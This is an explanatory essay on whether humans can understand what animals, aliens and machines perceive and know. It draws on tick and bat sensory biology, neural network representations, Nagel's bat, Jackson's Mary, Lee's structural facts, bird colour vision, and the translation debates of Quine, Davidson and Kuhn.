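# Translating knowledge across different bodies and senses: can humans understand what animals, aliens and machines know?

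## What does it mean to carry knowledge from one kind of body to another?

Every animal senses only some of what goes on around it, and different animals sense different things. A big brown bat finds a moth in the dark by listening to echoes too high for a human ear. A tick on a twig responds to the smell of a passing dog. Machines now add other cases, such as when a chess program chooses a strong move that no human player can explain.

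No single discipline is devoted to whether people can share what animals, aliens and machines perceive. The question draws on the philosophy of mind and language, sensory biology, research into blindness, and machine learning. In these fields, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them in a continuing loop, and its embodiment is the body, senses and means of action it uses to do so. The central question is whether one agent can understand what another has learned through a different kind of body, and what is lost in the process.

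### The tick and its umwelt

The Estonian-born biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) gave the field the term *Umwelt* in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*. The word is ordinary German for "environment", but he used it for the part of the world that a creature can perceive and act on. In an older translation of the book, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, he asks readers to picture a soap bubble around each animal in a meadow, containing everything that animal can perceive.

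His main example is the female tick. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her up to the tip of a twig, where she waits. Butyric acid, which the skin glands of mammals give off, triggers her drop. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot and burrows in. If she lands on something cold, she has missed, and she climbs back up. Taste plays no part, since ticks in experiments with artificial membranes drank any fluid of the right temperature. A dog's colour, shape and bark are not part of this umwelt.

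The tick's world has since turned out to be larger than that. In *Ticks home in on body heat*, Carr and Salgado (2019) released ticks of two American species in a metre-long box with a warm plate at one end, and the ticks walked towards the plate. They no longer did so when the researchers covered the plate with aluminium foil, which blocks radiant heat but still lets the plate warm the air, or when they sealed a tiny pit on the ticks' forelegs with wax. From the sensitivity they measured, Carr and Salgado estimate that a female lone star tick could detect a human's body heat from up to four metres away under ideal conditions. Carbon dioxide in the breath also makes ticks start searching.

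An earlier study had concluded that ticks do not use radiant heat at all. Carr and Salgado rebuilt that study's heat source, a cylinder of 37 °C water wrapped in foil and then cellophane, and found that it registered as 24.6 °C on their thermal camera. The ticks in the earlier study had received hardly any radiant heat. Anyone who reconstructs an animal's umwelt from outside has to guess which stimulus matters, and a wrong guess can make the animal appear to lack a sense it has.

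Feiten (2020), in *Mind After Uexküll*, separates a thin sense of "umwelt", the physical features an organism can detect and act on, from a full sense, the world as the organism experiences it. He argues that only the full sense does justice to von Uexküll, who wrote against the idea that animals are machines. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Feiten discusses, thinks that a simple robot could have an umwelt and experience nothing. The thin sense is the practical one for a comparison that includes machines, because it leaves the question of experience open. Von Uexküll himself sometimes left it open, as when he declined to ask how butyric acid smells to the tick and recorded only that it was significant in her world.

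### What counts as the body of a machine

Bats, humans, chess programs and language models differ in what information they receive and how they can act on it. A bat has ultrasound and wings. A human has colour vision, hands and speech, but hears almost none of the bat's calls. A chess program receives board positions and returns moves, without perceiving the physical pieces or whether its opponent is nervous. A language model receives text and images and returns text, and nearly all of its input is second-hand, since people wrote the sentences and took the photographs.

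Whether the two programs have bodies depends on the definition of embodiment. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) does not count agents as embodied if they exist only on the web and have no visual form. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, use the word only for spatial presence in the physical world. They add that a digital agent can still be "grounded" if its symbols get their meaning from something outside them, such as an environment that responds consistently to what the agent does. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats embodiment as a matter of degree. Its test is whether the agent's sensors, decision rule and means of action are part of the environment and so can be changed by it. Agents that learn in a simulation formally pass, although events in the simulation usually cannot change their senses or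 the set of actions available to them. Living organisms are the most embodied, since the world can rearrange any part of them.

The broad sense of "body" is the most useful for discussing the transfer of knowledge. It counts an artificial agent's inputs, its outputs and the machinery in between as its body, and it is useful because these determine what the agent could have learned and how it could show it. Such a body is also easy to change. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) describes add-ons that turn a model's output into robot movements, and models that learn to map vision and the sense of bodily position directly onto actions such as opening a cabinet.

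### Three kinds of knowledge, four ways of receiving it

"Knowledge" here covers at least three things. The first is facts that can be stated, such as that a moth is two metres away. The second is know-how, the practical knowledge of how to do something, which its owner may be unable to put into words. The third is phenomenal knowledge, which is knowing what an experience is like for the one who has it.

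According to Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, textbooks make a similar division, which philosophers have challenged in many ways. David Lewis held that knowing what an experience is like consists of the abilities to imagine, remember and recognise it. Others hold that it is knowledge of a fact, the one that answers the question "what is it like?". A third group thinks it is direct awareness of one's own experience. These views have different practical consequences for how someone could gain the knowledge. Training might be enough if Lewis is right, and a good enough description might be enough if the knowledge is of a fact. If it is direct awareness, the person must have the experience. There may be middle ground, since Cath argues that people can gain partial knowledge of experiences they have never had, and Lee, in *Knowing What It's Like*, argues that such knowledge runs along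 a spectrum from exact to approximate.

A person can receive another agent's knowledge in four ways. They may simply trust a result and act on it, or they may be able to predict what the other agent will do. Translation goes further, because the person has to map what the other agent represents onto something they already represent, with the content preserved. Understanding is the ability to use the knowledge in new cases and relate it to other things one knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses rain to illustrate how knowing differs from understanding. Someone can know that it is raining while knowing very little about why, whereas understanding requires a grasp of connections. The entry also reports Henk de Regt's point that feeling one has understood is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, so a test of understanding has to measure what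 people can do.

Achieving one of these four does not mean achieving the others. An owner can predict a dog's behaviour to the minute without knowing what the dog is smelling, and a reader can translate a sentence accurately without believing it.

A bat hunting a moth shows how much the combinations differ. *Simulated target search by bats using biomimetic SCAT biosonar model* (Simmons, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the big brown bat uses echoes to perceive a target's range and shape. The bat emits short pulses that sweep down from 100 to 20 kilohertz. The echo's delay grows by 5.8 milliseconds for every metre of distance, so a delay of 11.6 milliseconds means the moth is two metres away. Shape is harder to perceive because the moth's head, wings and abdomen each return a small echo, called a "glint", and the bat's inner ear blends everything that arrives within about 350 microseconds.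 The glints overlap and cancel each other at certain frequencies, leaving gaps whose spacing is one divided by the time between the glints. For example, two glints 100 microseconds apart, which means 1.7 centimetres apart on the target, leave gaps every 10 kilohertz. The bat's auditory system converts the gaps back into delays, so the bat perceives shape, like range, as distance.

| | Trust | Predict | Translate | Understand |
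|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fact:** where the moth is and how big | Is the echo reliable when nobody can see the moth? | Will the bat turn towards this echo or ignore it? | Which distance and size match this delay and these gaps? | What echo would an unfamiliar insect return? |
| **Know-how:** catching it | Does the bat catch moths often enough to count on? | Which path will it fly? | Can anyone write the skill down as a procedure? | What would have to change for a faster insect? |
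| **Phenomenal knowledge:** what the echo is like for the bat | Is there any experience there, given that no bat can testify to it? | Would the bat behave differently if the experience were different? | Does any human experience match it? | Which other experiences does it resemble, and in what respect? |

Some of these problems already have good answers. Converting an echo's delay into metres takes one division. An outside observer can also predict some of what a bat will do. *Dominant Glint Based Prey Localization in Horseshoe Bats* reports that horseshoe bats pursue only insects that produce glints in the echo, which for these bats come from beating wings, so an observer can expect them to ignore a moth that holds still. People can also record the echoes. *A comprehensive computational model of animal biosonar signal processing* analyses recordings from a live moth tethered in a hoop while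 a loudspeaker played bat-like pulses at it. The echoes grew and faded with the wingbeats.

Know-how is harder to carry over. Simmons and colleagues wrote a program that steers a simulated bat towards the nearest target, checks the spacing of its glints (the points that reflect sound) and moves on if the spacing is wrong. The program found the one correct target in a grid of 90. Anyone who reads code can follow the procedure, but reading it doesn't enable them to catch a moth in the dark. The program also captures only part of what a bat can do, because it works on a flat plane with targets of just two points.

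Humans can't learn anything about the bat's experience from the program. It draws its results as a picture, which the researchers stress is "our vision-oriented display", while the process inside the bat unfolds in time across many frequency channels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes the vehicle of understanding from its object. A map of Manhattan, for example, is a vehicle for understanding the streets, which are the object. The display gives humans a new vehicle for understanding the bat's object, the moth, but not the bat's own vehicle, let alone the experience of using it.

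### How a neural network holds information

A brain holds information in the activity of its nerve cells, while a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, holds it in lists of numbers called vectors. An internal state that stands for something in the world, in a brain or in a network, is called a representation. A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a vector, multiplies and adds its numbers according to adjustable settings, and passes on a new vector. Training repeatedly nudges the settings until the last layer gives the output the trainers want, such as the next word in a text or a good chess move.

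Words are the easiest example of why similar things end up close together. A programmer could give every word its own slot, so that the vector for "moth" has a 1 in the moth slot and 0 everywhere else. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists two drawbacks: the vectors become enormous, and any two words lie exactly √2 apart, so "moth" is no nearer to "butterfly" than to "invoice". Instead, a program can learn a shorter vector for each word, of perhaps 500 or 1,000 numbers, based on which words appear near each other in real text. "Moth" and "butterfly" both appear near "wings" and "caterpillar", so training moves their vectors closer together.

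Suppose each vector has three numbers instead of 500, and training gives "moth" the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), "butterfly" (0.8, 0.2, 0.3) and "invoice" (0.1, 0.9, 0.7). The distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. This distance is about 0.14 between "moth" and "butterfly" and 1.2 between "moth" and "invoice".

Two papers from 2026 support this account of where the layout comes from. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* measures how close words are in meaning using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of kinds. On average, words near each other in the tree appear together more often, and this tendency fades quickly with distance. The paper derives the layout of word vectors from that pattern, in a simplified model that ignores the irregularities of individual words. *Symmetry in language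 statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* finds the layout it predicts both in simple word models and in transformers, the design behind modern language models. The layout persists even when the researchers change the word statistics considerably, because many words together determine it.

*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) notes that the individual numbers in a vector usually don't mean anything by themselves. The meaning comes from how whole vectors are positioned relative to one another. Rotating the entire set can change every number while keeping all the distances the same. A word's vector in a transformer also depends on context, so "bat" gets one vector next to "cave" and another next to "baseball".

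Networks treat other inputs in much the same way. A chess network turns a position into a vector and computes its move from that vector, so positions that call for similar play tend to have similar vectors. Similarity therefore depends on what the agent takes in and what it has to do. A model trained on text puts moths near butterflies because people write about them in similar ways, while a bat that sorted things by echo might put moths closer to fluttering leaves.

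### The proposal, and the reasons to doubt it

One proposal is that agents with different bodies can exchange knowledge through whatever senses, actions or surroundings they share. Humans and bats share the air, the moths in it and physical distances. Humans share a board and the rules of the game with a chess program, and a vast amount of text with a language model. The proposal is difficult to refute when stated this loosely. It would count against the proposal if two agents had plenty in common but one had knowledge it still could not pass to the other, however much time and training the recipient got.

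There are several reasons to expect such failures. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, using the bat as his example, argued that only creatures with a similar point of view can grasp the facts about an experience. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have raised the possibility of alien content, meaning in another system that matches no human concept. Words may convey meaning only between speakers who have already learned much the same things through their bodies. A device that feeds camera images to the skin may deliver visual information without the experience of seeing. Two minds may arrange their concepts in the same pattern and still mean different things by them. Animal signals may lack the kind of content that a human sentence can express. The skill of a program like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, may be too large or intricate for a human to learn. A machine's explanation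 in human words may not match the computation that produced its answer. People may also end up relying on results without being able to follow the steps that matter, a condition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys named epistemic opacity.

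## Can we know what another creature's experience is like?

A human can calculate a moth's distance from the same echo that a bat uses, and can write a program that hunts by it. Finding out what the echo is like for the bat is a different problem. Most philosophical writing on that question goes back to Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Nagel was mainly addressing the mind-body problem, the question of how experience relates to the physical brain, and he used the bat in only one step of his argument.

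### Nagel's argument

Nagel writes that an organism has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. He explains in a footnote that "like" refers to how things are for the subject, not to what the experience resembles. He assumes that bats meet this condition because they are mammals, and he sees no more reason to doubt their experience than that of mice or whales.

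Nagel then links experience to a point of view, by which he means a type that many individuals can share. This is why one person can often say correctly what another is feeling. But to understand such a statement from the inside, the speaker has to be similar enough to the other to take up the same point of view, and the less similar they are, the harder this gets. Even two humans can be too different. Nagel thinks the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth is inaccessible to him too.

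Nagel argues that imagination cannot tell us what it is like to be a bat, because it draws only on our own experience. A person can picture having webbed arms, catching insects in the mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day. To the extent that this works, the person learns what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat, not what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Adding to human experience or taking things away from it gets no closer, in Nagel's view. Even someone who was slowly turning into a bat could not imagine beforehand what the later stages would be like.

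Nagel argues that humans can form only a "schematic conception" of what it is like to be a bat. From a bat's anatomy and behaviour, people can conclude that sonar is a form of three-dimensional forward perception and that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. But each of these experiences also has a specific character, which humans cannot conceive. Nagel answers those who doubt that this character exists by imagining Martians who study humans. If the Martians could not conceive of human experience, they might conclude that only a few general labels applied to us, and we know they would be wrong.

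On Nagel's account, more physical science does not help, because it moves away from any particular creature's viewpoint. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning perfectly well. The flash is only how lightning appears to creatures with eyes, so a physicist who ignores it gets nearer to what lightning is. But studying an experience means studying how things appear to the subject, so someone who sets aside the bat's viewpoint has nothing left to study. Nagel thinks nobody yet understands how physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical, could be true, though he does not conclude that it is false.

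Nagel's argument is more convincing about imagining an experience than about understanding it. The attic example makes it plausible that imagination has limits. Whether imagination is the only way to grasp something about an experience is a separate question, which Nagel returns to at the end of the essay.

### Mary, who knows everything about colour except how it looks

In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson built an argument against physicalism on a similar intuition. He imagined a man called Fred, who sees at least one colour that nobody else can see. Physiologists could find out everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour is like. In the same text, reprinted as *The Qualia Problem*, Jackson then imagined an operation that lets other people see as Fred does. They would learn something more about his experience, although they already had all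 the physical information.

Mary, the second character, became far more famous. She is a brilliant scientist who studies the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white monitor, and learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or call the sky blue. It seemed obvious to Jackson that she learns something when she leaves the room and first sees red, and that physicalism therefore leaves something out. In his version, part of what she learns is what other people's experiences of red were like all along.

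The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* breaks this reasoning into its assumptions, and each of the main replies denies one of them. On David Lewis's ability view, Mary can now imagine and recognise red but has learned no new fact. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that a person has to know what red is like before they can have those abilities. This leaves open whether Mary has also learned a fact.

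The other common reply is that Mary gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Someone may know that a glass contains water and later learn to think of the same stuff as H₂O. Similarly, Mary already knew about the brain state that is seeing red, and now she has a second concept for it, which people ordinarily get by being in that state. Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019), in *Notes to Qualia*, treat this reply as one case of a wider physicalist strategy that relies on such "phenomenal concepts".

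Jackson later became a physicalist. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* puts the number of published papers on Mary at more than a thousand. Who is right matters less than one might expect for sharing knowledge between different bodies. If either reply works, physicalism survives, but Mary still lacks something as long as she stays in her room, and neither reply suggests she could get it from a book. Lewis's reply is slightly more hopeful, since an ability might come from some other kind of training.

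### What a bat's brain reveals

The philosopher Kathleen Akins thought that people were giving up on understanding the bat's experience before they had looked at the evidence. Her paper *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993) goes through the neuroscience of echolocation and argues that such objective study brings us closer to a creature's subjective experience, whereas Nagel had expected it to lead us away. Allen-Hermanson, in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, describes the two kinds of result Akins has in mind. Some are negative constraints, such as that infrared light cannot contribute to how things look to monkeys, because they do not detect it. Others are positive characterisations, such as that an animal that can tell red from green probably has some corresponding difference in its colour experience.

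Akins disagreed with biologists as well as Nagel. Salzani recounts in *Looking at Bats* (2022) that Donald Griffin, who discovered echolocation in bats with Robert Galambos, proposed that listening takes the place of seeing for them. Richard Dawkins went further and suggested that bats use echoes to build the same sort of internal model of space that humans build from light. Akins thinks this is probably wrong. A bat hunting a moth goes through a fixed sequence of search, approach and capture, and changes its calls at each stage to get the information it needs next. It drops information it no longer needs, and by the end it has a very precise measure of the moth's distance and perhaps little else.

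Akins asks readers to imagine a tiny pilot inside the bat's brain, the "wingflapper", who reads dials showing the target's range and direction and uses them to work the wings. A fairly simple control system could do the pilot's job without needing to combine the readings into a scene. Akins therefore suspects that sonar gives the bat neither an image nor a world of objects, and she adds that the bat may have no point of view at all.

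Allen-Hermanson gives good reasons to reject that last claim. When a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat keeps up its capture calls or returns to the approach stage, whereas a creature following a rigid script would go back to searching. This suggests that the bat remembers what it is chasing. Narrowly tuned nerve cells are weak evidence for the claim, because human vision also relies on cells that respond only to edges or simple forms, and humans see objects. Bats also have eyes, and a partly deafened little brown bat can avoid strings two millimetres thick by sight in dim light. So even if its sonar involved no experience, there could still be something it is like to be the bat.

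The dispute supports Akins's approach more than her conclusion. Both sides use evidence about memory, flight paths and nerve cells to argue over whether the bat's sonar presents objects in a space, which is a question about the bat's experience. This goes further than Nagel's few general labels. Still, all of the evidence concerns what the bat can tell apart, combine or remember, and nobody in the dispute tries to say how an echo feels.

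### Nagel's own way forward

Nagel ended his essay by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experience that does not depend on empathy or imagination, so that a being incapable of having the experience could understand the description. It would not capture everything, and he suggested starting with humans, by developing concepts that could explain to a person blind from birth what seeing is like. He thought comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" were useless, but that the structural features of perception might be easier to describe.

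Salzani nevertheless summarises Nagel's essay as holding that we ultimately cannot know what a bat's experience is like, and reports that Griffin accused Nagel of "paralytic perfectionism", of refusing to investigate anything that one cannot know completely. In 2024 Nagel protested that Carolyn Ristau, who had written a book about Griffin, had seriously misrepresented him by attributing to him the view that a bat's experience is completely unknowable. He considered the discoveries of Griffin and others exactly what he had hoped for from an objective phenomenology.

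The original text largely supports him. In a footnote to the 1974 essay, Nagel denies that his point was that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat. He allows for rough or partial conceptions, and even suggests that blind people who detect objects by clicking might imagine a bat's sonar better than others can. But in the preface to a new edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) also recalls pointing out that "we didn't and couldn't know" what the bat's experience was like for the bat. In the preface he probably means the full and specific character of the experience, whereas his protest is about partial knowledge, so the two statements are consistent. Still, readers who took him to mean that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat had some encouragement.

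### Lee's argument: structure without quality

Nagel never said exactly which facts about an experience an outsider could grasp. The philosopher Andrew Lee has since proposed an answer, which starts with defining a point of view as the set of experiences a creature is capable of having. A fact is objective if a creature could understand it from any point of view, and subjective if it could do so only from some. Understanding a fact means grasping what it would be for the fact to hold, which doesn't require knowing whether it does. For example, we understand the claim that the universe contains a prime number of electrons, even if nobody could ever check it.

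On Lee's account, facts about specific qualities, such as how red looks or how pain feels, are subjective. To understand them, a creature needs concepts of those qualities, and Lee identifies four ways to get them. It can attend to one of its own experiences or abstract from several. It can extrapolate, as when someone who knows many blues forms an idea of a shade they have never seen. It can also recombine, as when someone who has seen red and heard a trumpet thinks of having both experiences at once. All four depend on experiences within the creature's range, so even a creature that used them perfectly would never form a concept of a radically different kind of quality.

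Structural facts are another matter. In Lee's strict sense, such a fact specifies that something is an experience and how it is structured, and nothing more. It might concern how many dimensions a family of experiences varies along, which experience is part of which, or how similar each is to the others. As a rule of thumb, structure is whatever a mathematical model can capture completely. The argument then runs as follows:

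1. To understand a structural fact about an experience, a creature needs the general concept of experience and some purely structural concepts, such as part, distance or dimension.
2. Every creature with a point of view has experiences of some kind, so it has all the experience it needs to form the general concept. It may not be clever enough to do so, but that is a limit of its intellect and has nothing to do with its senses.
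3. Structural concepts are the ones that people use in mathematics and physics, and they do not require any particular kind of experience. Humans can think about a space with a trillion dimensions without ever having experienced one.
4. Structural facts about experience are therefore objective. A sufficiently intelligent creature with any experience at all could understand them, however foreign the experience in question.

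The third step is the most open to challenge, because experience may have a special structure of its own that geometric concepts do not fit. Lee replies that we can sensibly ask whether time as we experience it and time itself are both continuous, and that the question would make no sense unless "continuous" meant the same in both cases. This reply is persuasive for continuity and for counting dimensions, but less clearly so for similarity, because people learn what it is for two experiences to be alike partly by having experiences. Lee could answer that people also learn about distance partly by walking, but that geometry does not depend on being able to walk.

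Lee makes the surprising point that an outsider can understand even very specific facts about the structure of a creature's experience. For example, humans can understand the statement that an alien's experiences form an unbounded, symmetrical space of seven dimensions, although it rules out nearly every alternative. Specific facts about quality are harder to grasp, since an outsider can more easily understand that a creature feels something unpleasant than exactly how a burn feels. Lee's point is an advance on Nagel's schematic conception, which consisted of general types.

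Lee stipulates that a being without experience has no point of view, so his argument, like Nagel's, concerns only agents that have experience. A machine's knowledge of chess or proteins may not pose the same problem, since anyone can study a chess position or a protein from many points of view, just as they can study lightning.

### A worked example: four kinds of cone

Colour vision depends on cones, light-sensitive cells in the eye. Most people have three types of cone, and many birds have four, one of which responds to ultraviolet or violet light. Each type reduces the incoming light to a single number, which is the amount of light at every wavelength, weighted by the cone's sensitivity there and added up:

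*rᵢ = ∫ L(λ) Sᵢ(λ) dλ*

Here *L(λ)* is the light at wavelength *λ*, *Sᵢ(λ)* is the sensitivity of cone type *i*, and *rᵢ* is its response. Humans have three cone types, which produce three numbers, so human colours fill a three-dimensional space that people usually describe by hue, saturation and brightness. With a fourth cone type, the space can have up to four dimensions.

Suppose one petal produces responses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in a bird's ultraviolet, short-wave, medium-wave and long-wave cones, and another produces 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For simplicity, suppose also that a human's three cones respond the same way as the bird's last three. Both petals then produce 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the human's cones, so the human cannot tell them apart by colour, but the bird's ultraviolet response gives it the information to do so.

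The bird's extra number changes the shape of its colour space. Dividing each cone type's response by the total sets brightness aside. The resulting proportions add up to one, so two of them are enough to specify the rest for a human, and three for a bird. Human colours of equal brightness then fit on a flat triangle, and the bird's fit inside a solid tetrahedron. The neutral point, where a colour looks grey or white, lies near the middle. Distance from it corresponds to saturation, and direction to hue. On the triangle, the directions form a ring, which is why painters can arrange hues on a colour wheel. In the tetrahedron, they form the surface of a sphere, so a bird's hues would have to be arranged on a globe.

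People see purple when light excites the long-wave and short-wave cones much more than the medium-wave cones between them, which no single wavelength does. When cone types are ordered by wavelength, three types include only one pair that are not neighbours, but four include three such pairs: ultraviolet and medium, ultraviolet and long, and short and long. A bird that uses all four types could therefore see several counterparts to purple, families of hue that appear nowhere in the rainbow. Anyone can follow this reasoning without having seen ultraviolet, and if Fred's extra colour came from a fourth cone type, his colleagues could apply the same reasoning to him.

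The number of cone types sets only an upper limit on the dimensions of an animal's colour vision. The brain of an animal with four cone types may not compare all four signals, so researchers have to test the animal's behaviour, for example by finding how many adjustable lights it takes to match any other light. Lee insists that there is also a gap between behaviour and experience. Someone could know every physical fact about a creature, and know that it was conscious, without being able to deduce whether its experiences vary along one dimension or ten.

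The human eye shows how easily inferences from anatomy to experience go wrong. In *Low-Res Consciousness*, Yetter-Chappell points out that the retina has no light-sensing cells where the optic nerve attaches. An alien anatomist might expect a person with one eye closed to see a hole there, but people see none. Yetter-Chappell trusts the inference more when anatomy and testimony agree. For instance, a water bottle at the edge of her vision looks coloured without looking any particular colour, and the edge of the retina has far fewer cones. Birds can't describe what they see, so although humans can understand the claim that a bird's hues form a globe, their evidence that its experience has this shape remains indirect.

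### Is structure enough?

As a vision scientist, Mary could learn every distance in the human colour space without leaving her room. If she still learns something when she sees a tomato, it cannot be a structural fact, because she already knew all of those. Lee agrees that structure does not fully characterise an experience. His example is an alien sense whose experiences have exactly the same structure as human colours. They might be colours or something closer to smells, and nobody could tell which from the structure alone.

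Akins (1993), in *A bat without qualities?*, thinks this division is a mistake. She does not think it makes sense to suppose that an experience could feel exactly like seeing the scene in front of you now and yet represent quite different objects. She argues that this supposition is what makes it tempting to believe that science could reveal the shape of an experience but miss its "tone or shading". If quality and content always go together, a full account of what an echo represents to a bat would leave out less than Lee supposes.

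She may be right that the two cannot be separated, but it doesn't follow that a person can work out one from the other. Mary knows what people's experiences of red represent and how they compare with experiences of orange, yet that does not seem enough for her to know how red looks. The British philosopher Colin McGinn would say the same of the bat. In *Bat Science*, he holds that we know about the mind only by experiencing it, and so cannot have a complete science of animals whose psychology is radically unlike ours. That is plausible if "complete" is taken strictly, and it allows for an extensive, though incomplete, science.

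A dog's sense of smell is a good example of what we could learn from such a science. Yetter-Chappell explains that dogs smell in stereo, because their brains keep track of which nostril an odour reached, so they can sense where it comes from. To a human, the smell of fresh bread is at most "here", with no direction. A person who learns this still doesn't know what the dog's smells are like, but no longer makes the natural mistake of picturing a dog's sense of smell as a stronger version of their own. They can also work out new things, such as that two odours on opposite sides could seem as separate to the dog as two voices do to a human. This is understanding, but not full phenomenal knowledge, which would apparently require having the dog's experience or one very like it.

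People can usually understand more than the structure of a real animal's experience. Humans have smelled bread, heard echoes and felt hunger, so they can attach at least some familiar qualities to the structure they work out for a dog or a bat. Lee expects us to be limited to structure only with an inconceivably exotic creature, one whose experience shares no qualities with ours.

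## Could another mind's concepts be impossible to translate?

A creature or machine might have different concepts from ours as well as different experiences. A concept is roughly a way of sorting things, and another mind might sort them in a way that no human language does. Lee argued that any sufficiently intelligent creature with experience could acquire structural concepts such as distance and dimension, but most concepts are not structural. Philosophers first studied the problem with human languages and old scientific theories, and they still disagree about whether a language could be completely untranslatable.

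### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who meets a community whose language is unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. Quine called her task radical translation, which means translating with only people's behaviour and surroundings as evidence.

Once the linguist has worked out which responses mean yes and no, she can test her guess by saying "gavagai?" in different situations. Suppose people say yes whenever a rabbit is in view and never otherwise. "Gavagai" could still refer to a rabbit, to the attached parts of a rabbit, or to a brief stage in a rabbit's life, because whenever one of these is in view, so are the others. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

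Asking whether two things are the same gavagai doesn't settle the matter, because the translator also has to guess the local word for "same". Suppose she points to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that, and people say yes. Their answer seems to rule out rabbit parts, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But if the word she took for "same" really means "belongs to the same animal as", people who talk about rabbit parts would also say yes. A translator can always make up for a different translation of one word by translating others differently. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each other, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

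In practice, the linguist will choose "rabbit" because it comes naturally to an English speaker. This may cause her problems later if the rest of the language is structured differently from English. Still, the worry about an alien mind is that there might be no translation at all, whereas Quine's difficulty is that there are too many.

### Davidson's case against total failure

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a completely untranslatable language makes no sense. A conceptual scheme is the system of concepts through which a mind is supposed to view the world. Davidson assumed that two people share a scheme if someone could translate one's language into the other's. People with a completely different scheme from ours would then have a language we couldn't translate any significant part of.

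Davidson accepts that any evidence that we could not interpret some activity would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. This would be a quick way to dismiss the possibility of an untranslatable language, but he thinks the claim needs an argument, because otherwise it just makes translatability a requirement for language by decree. He therefore looks for some other way to recognise a language.

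Some suggest that a language organises the world, or our experience of it. Davidson replies that a person can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself. Organising requires separate items, and a language that picks out the same items as ours would be very like ours. Another suggestion is that a language, or a theory stated in it, fits experience. But a theory that fits all possible evidence, past and future, is simply true. The alien scheme would then have to be largely true but untranslatable, and Davidson thinks we cannot understand truth independently of translation.

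Here he relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence in that language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of this statement translates the German sentence into the language of the theory, so nobody can write the statement without a translation.

Davidson also imagines that we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian ourselves. We would then have to trust a Saturnian who seemed to say that he was translating Plutonian, and we might start to wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian correctly.

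The step from Tarski is the least secure. Tarski's requirement determines what a theory of truth stated in English must contain, but it doesn't rule out true sentences that nobody can put into English. Davidson concludes that we could never be "in a position to judge" that others had radically different concepts, which leaves open whether they do.

Davidson is less strict about partial failure. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place.) If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently and has made no mistake about the boat. This interpretation depends on assuming that most of his other beliefs are true. Davidson calls this assumption charity and thinks nobody can interpret a speaker without it. He infers that no clear line separates a difference in concepts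 from a difference in beliefs. He also allows that one language may have a simple predicate that no predicate in another language matches. We can notice such a gap because we can translate most of what surrounds it.

### People who can never understand what others do

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel objected to Davidson by comparing us with people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They could never understand general relativity. If they were the only people who existed, one of them might argue that it made no sense to speak of truths they could never understand, and he would be wrong. Nagel thinks some higher beings could likewise understand truths that we never could.

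*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* offers a reply on Davidson's behalf. A child may know all the words needed to state a truth and still be unable to conceive it. In the same way, our language might be able to express every truth, including some that no human mind could conceive. Davidson can then keep his claim about language while admitting that our minds have limits.

The reply works, but it is of little use to anyone who hopes to learn from another mind, because no human could understand the translation. Nagel's comparison also describes only a partial failure of translation, since people with a mental age of nine can follow much of what other adults say, and so can recognise that they are speaking. But it does undermine any inference from "we could never recognise it" to "it could not exist".

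### Kuhn: learning a language without translating it

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, was one of Davidson's main targets. He and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had described successive scientific theories as incommensurable. Kuhn recalls in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) that they both thought words like "force" and "mass" often changed their meaning when the theory changed, so that nobody could define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. The term "incommensurable" comes from geometry, where it describes lengths such as the side and the hypotenuse of a right triangle with two equal sides. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both.

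Davidson pointed out that Kuhn explained old theories very well in modern English, which makes it hard to see how those theories could be untranslatable.

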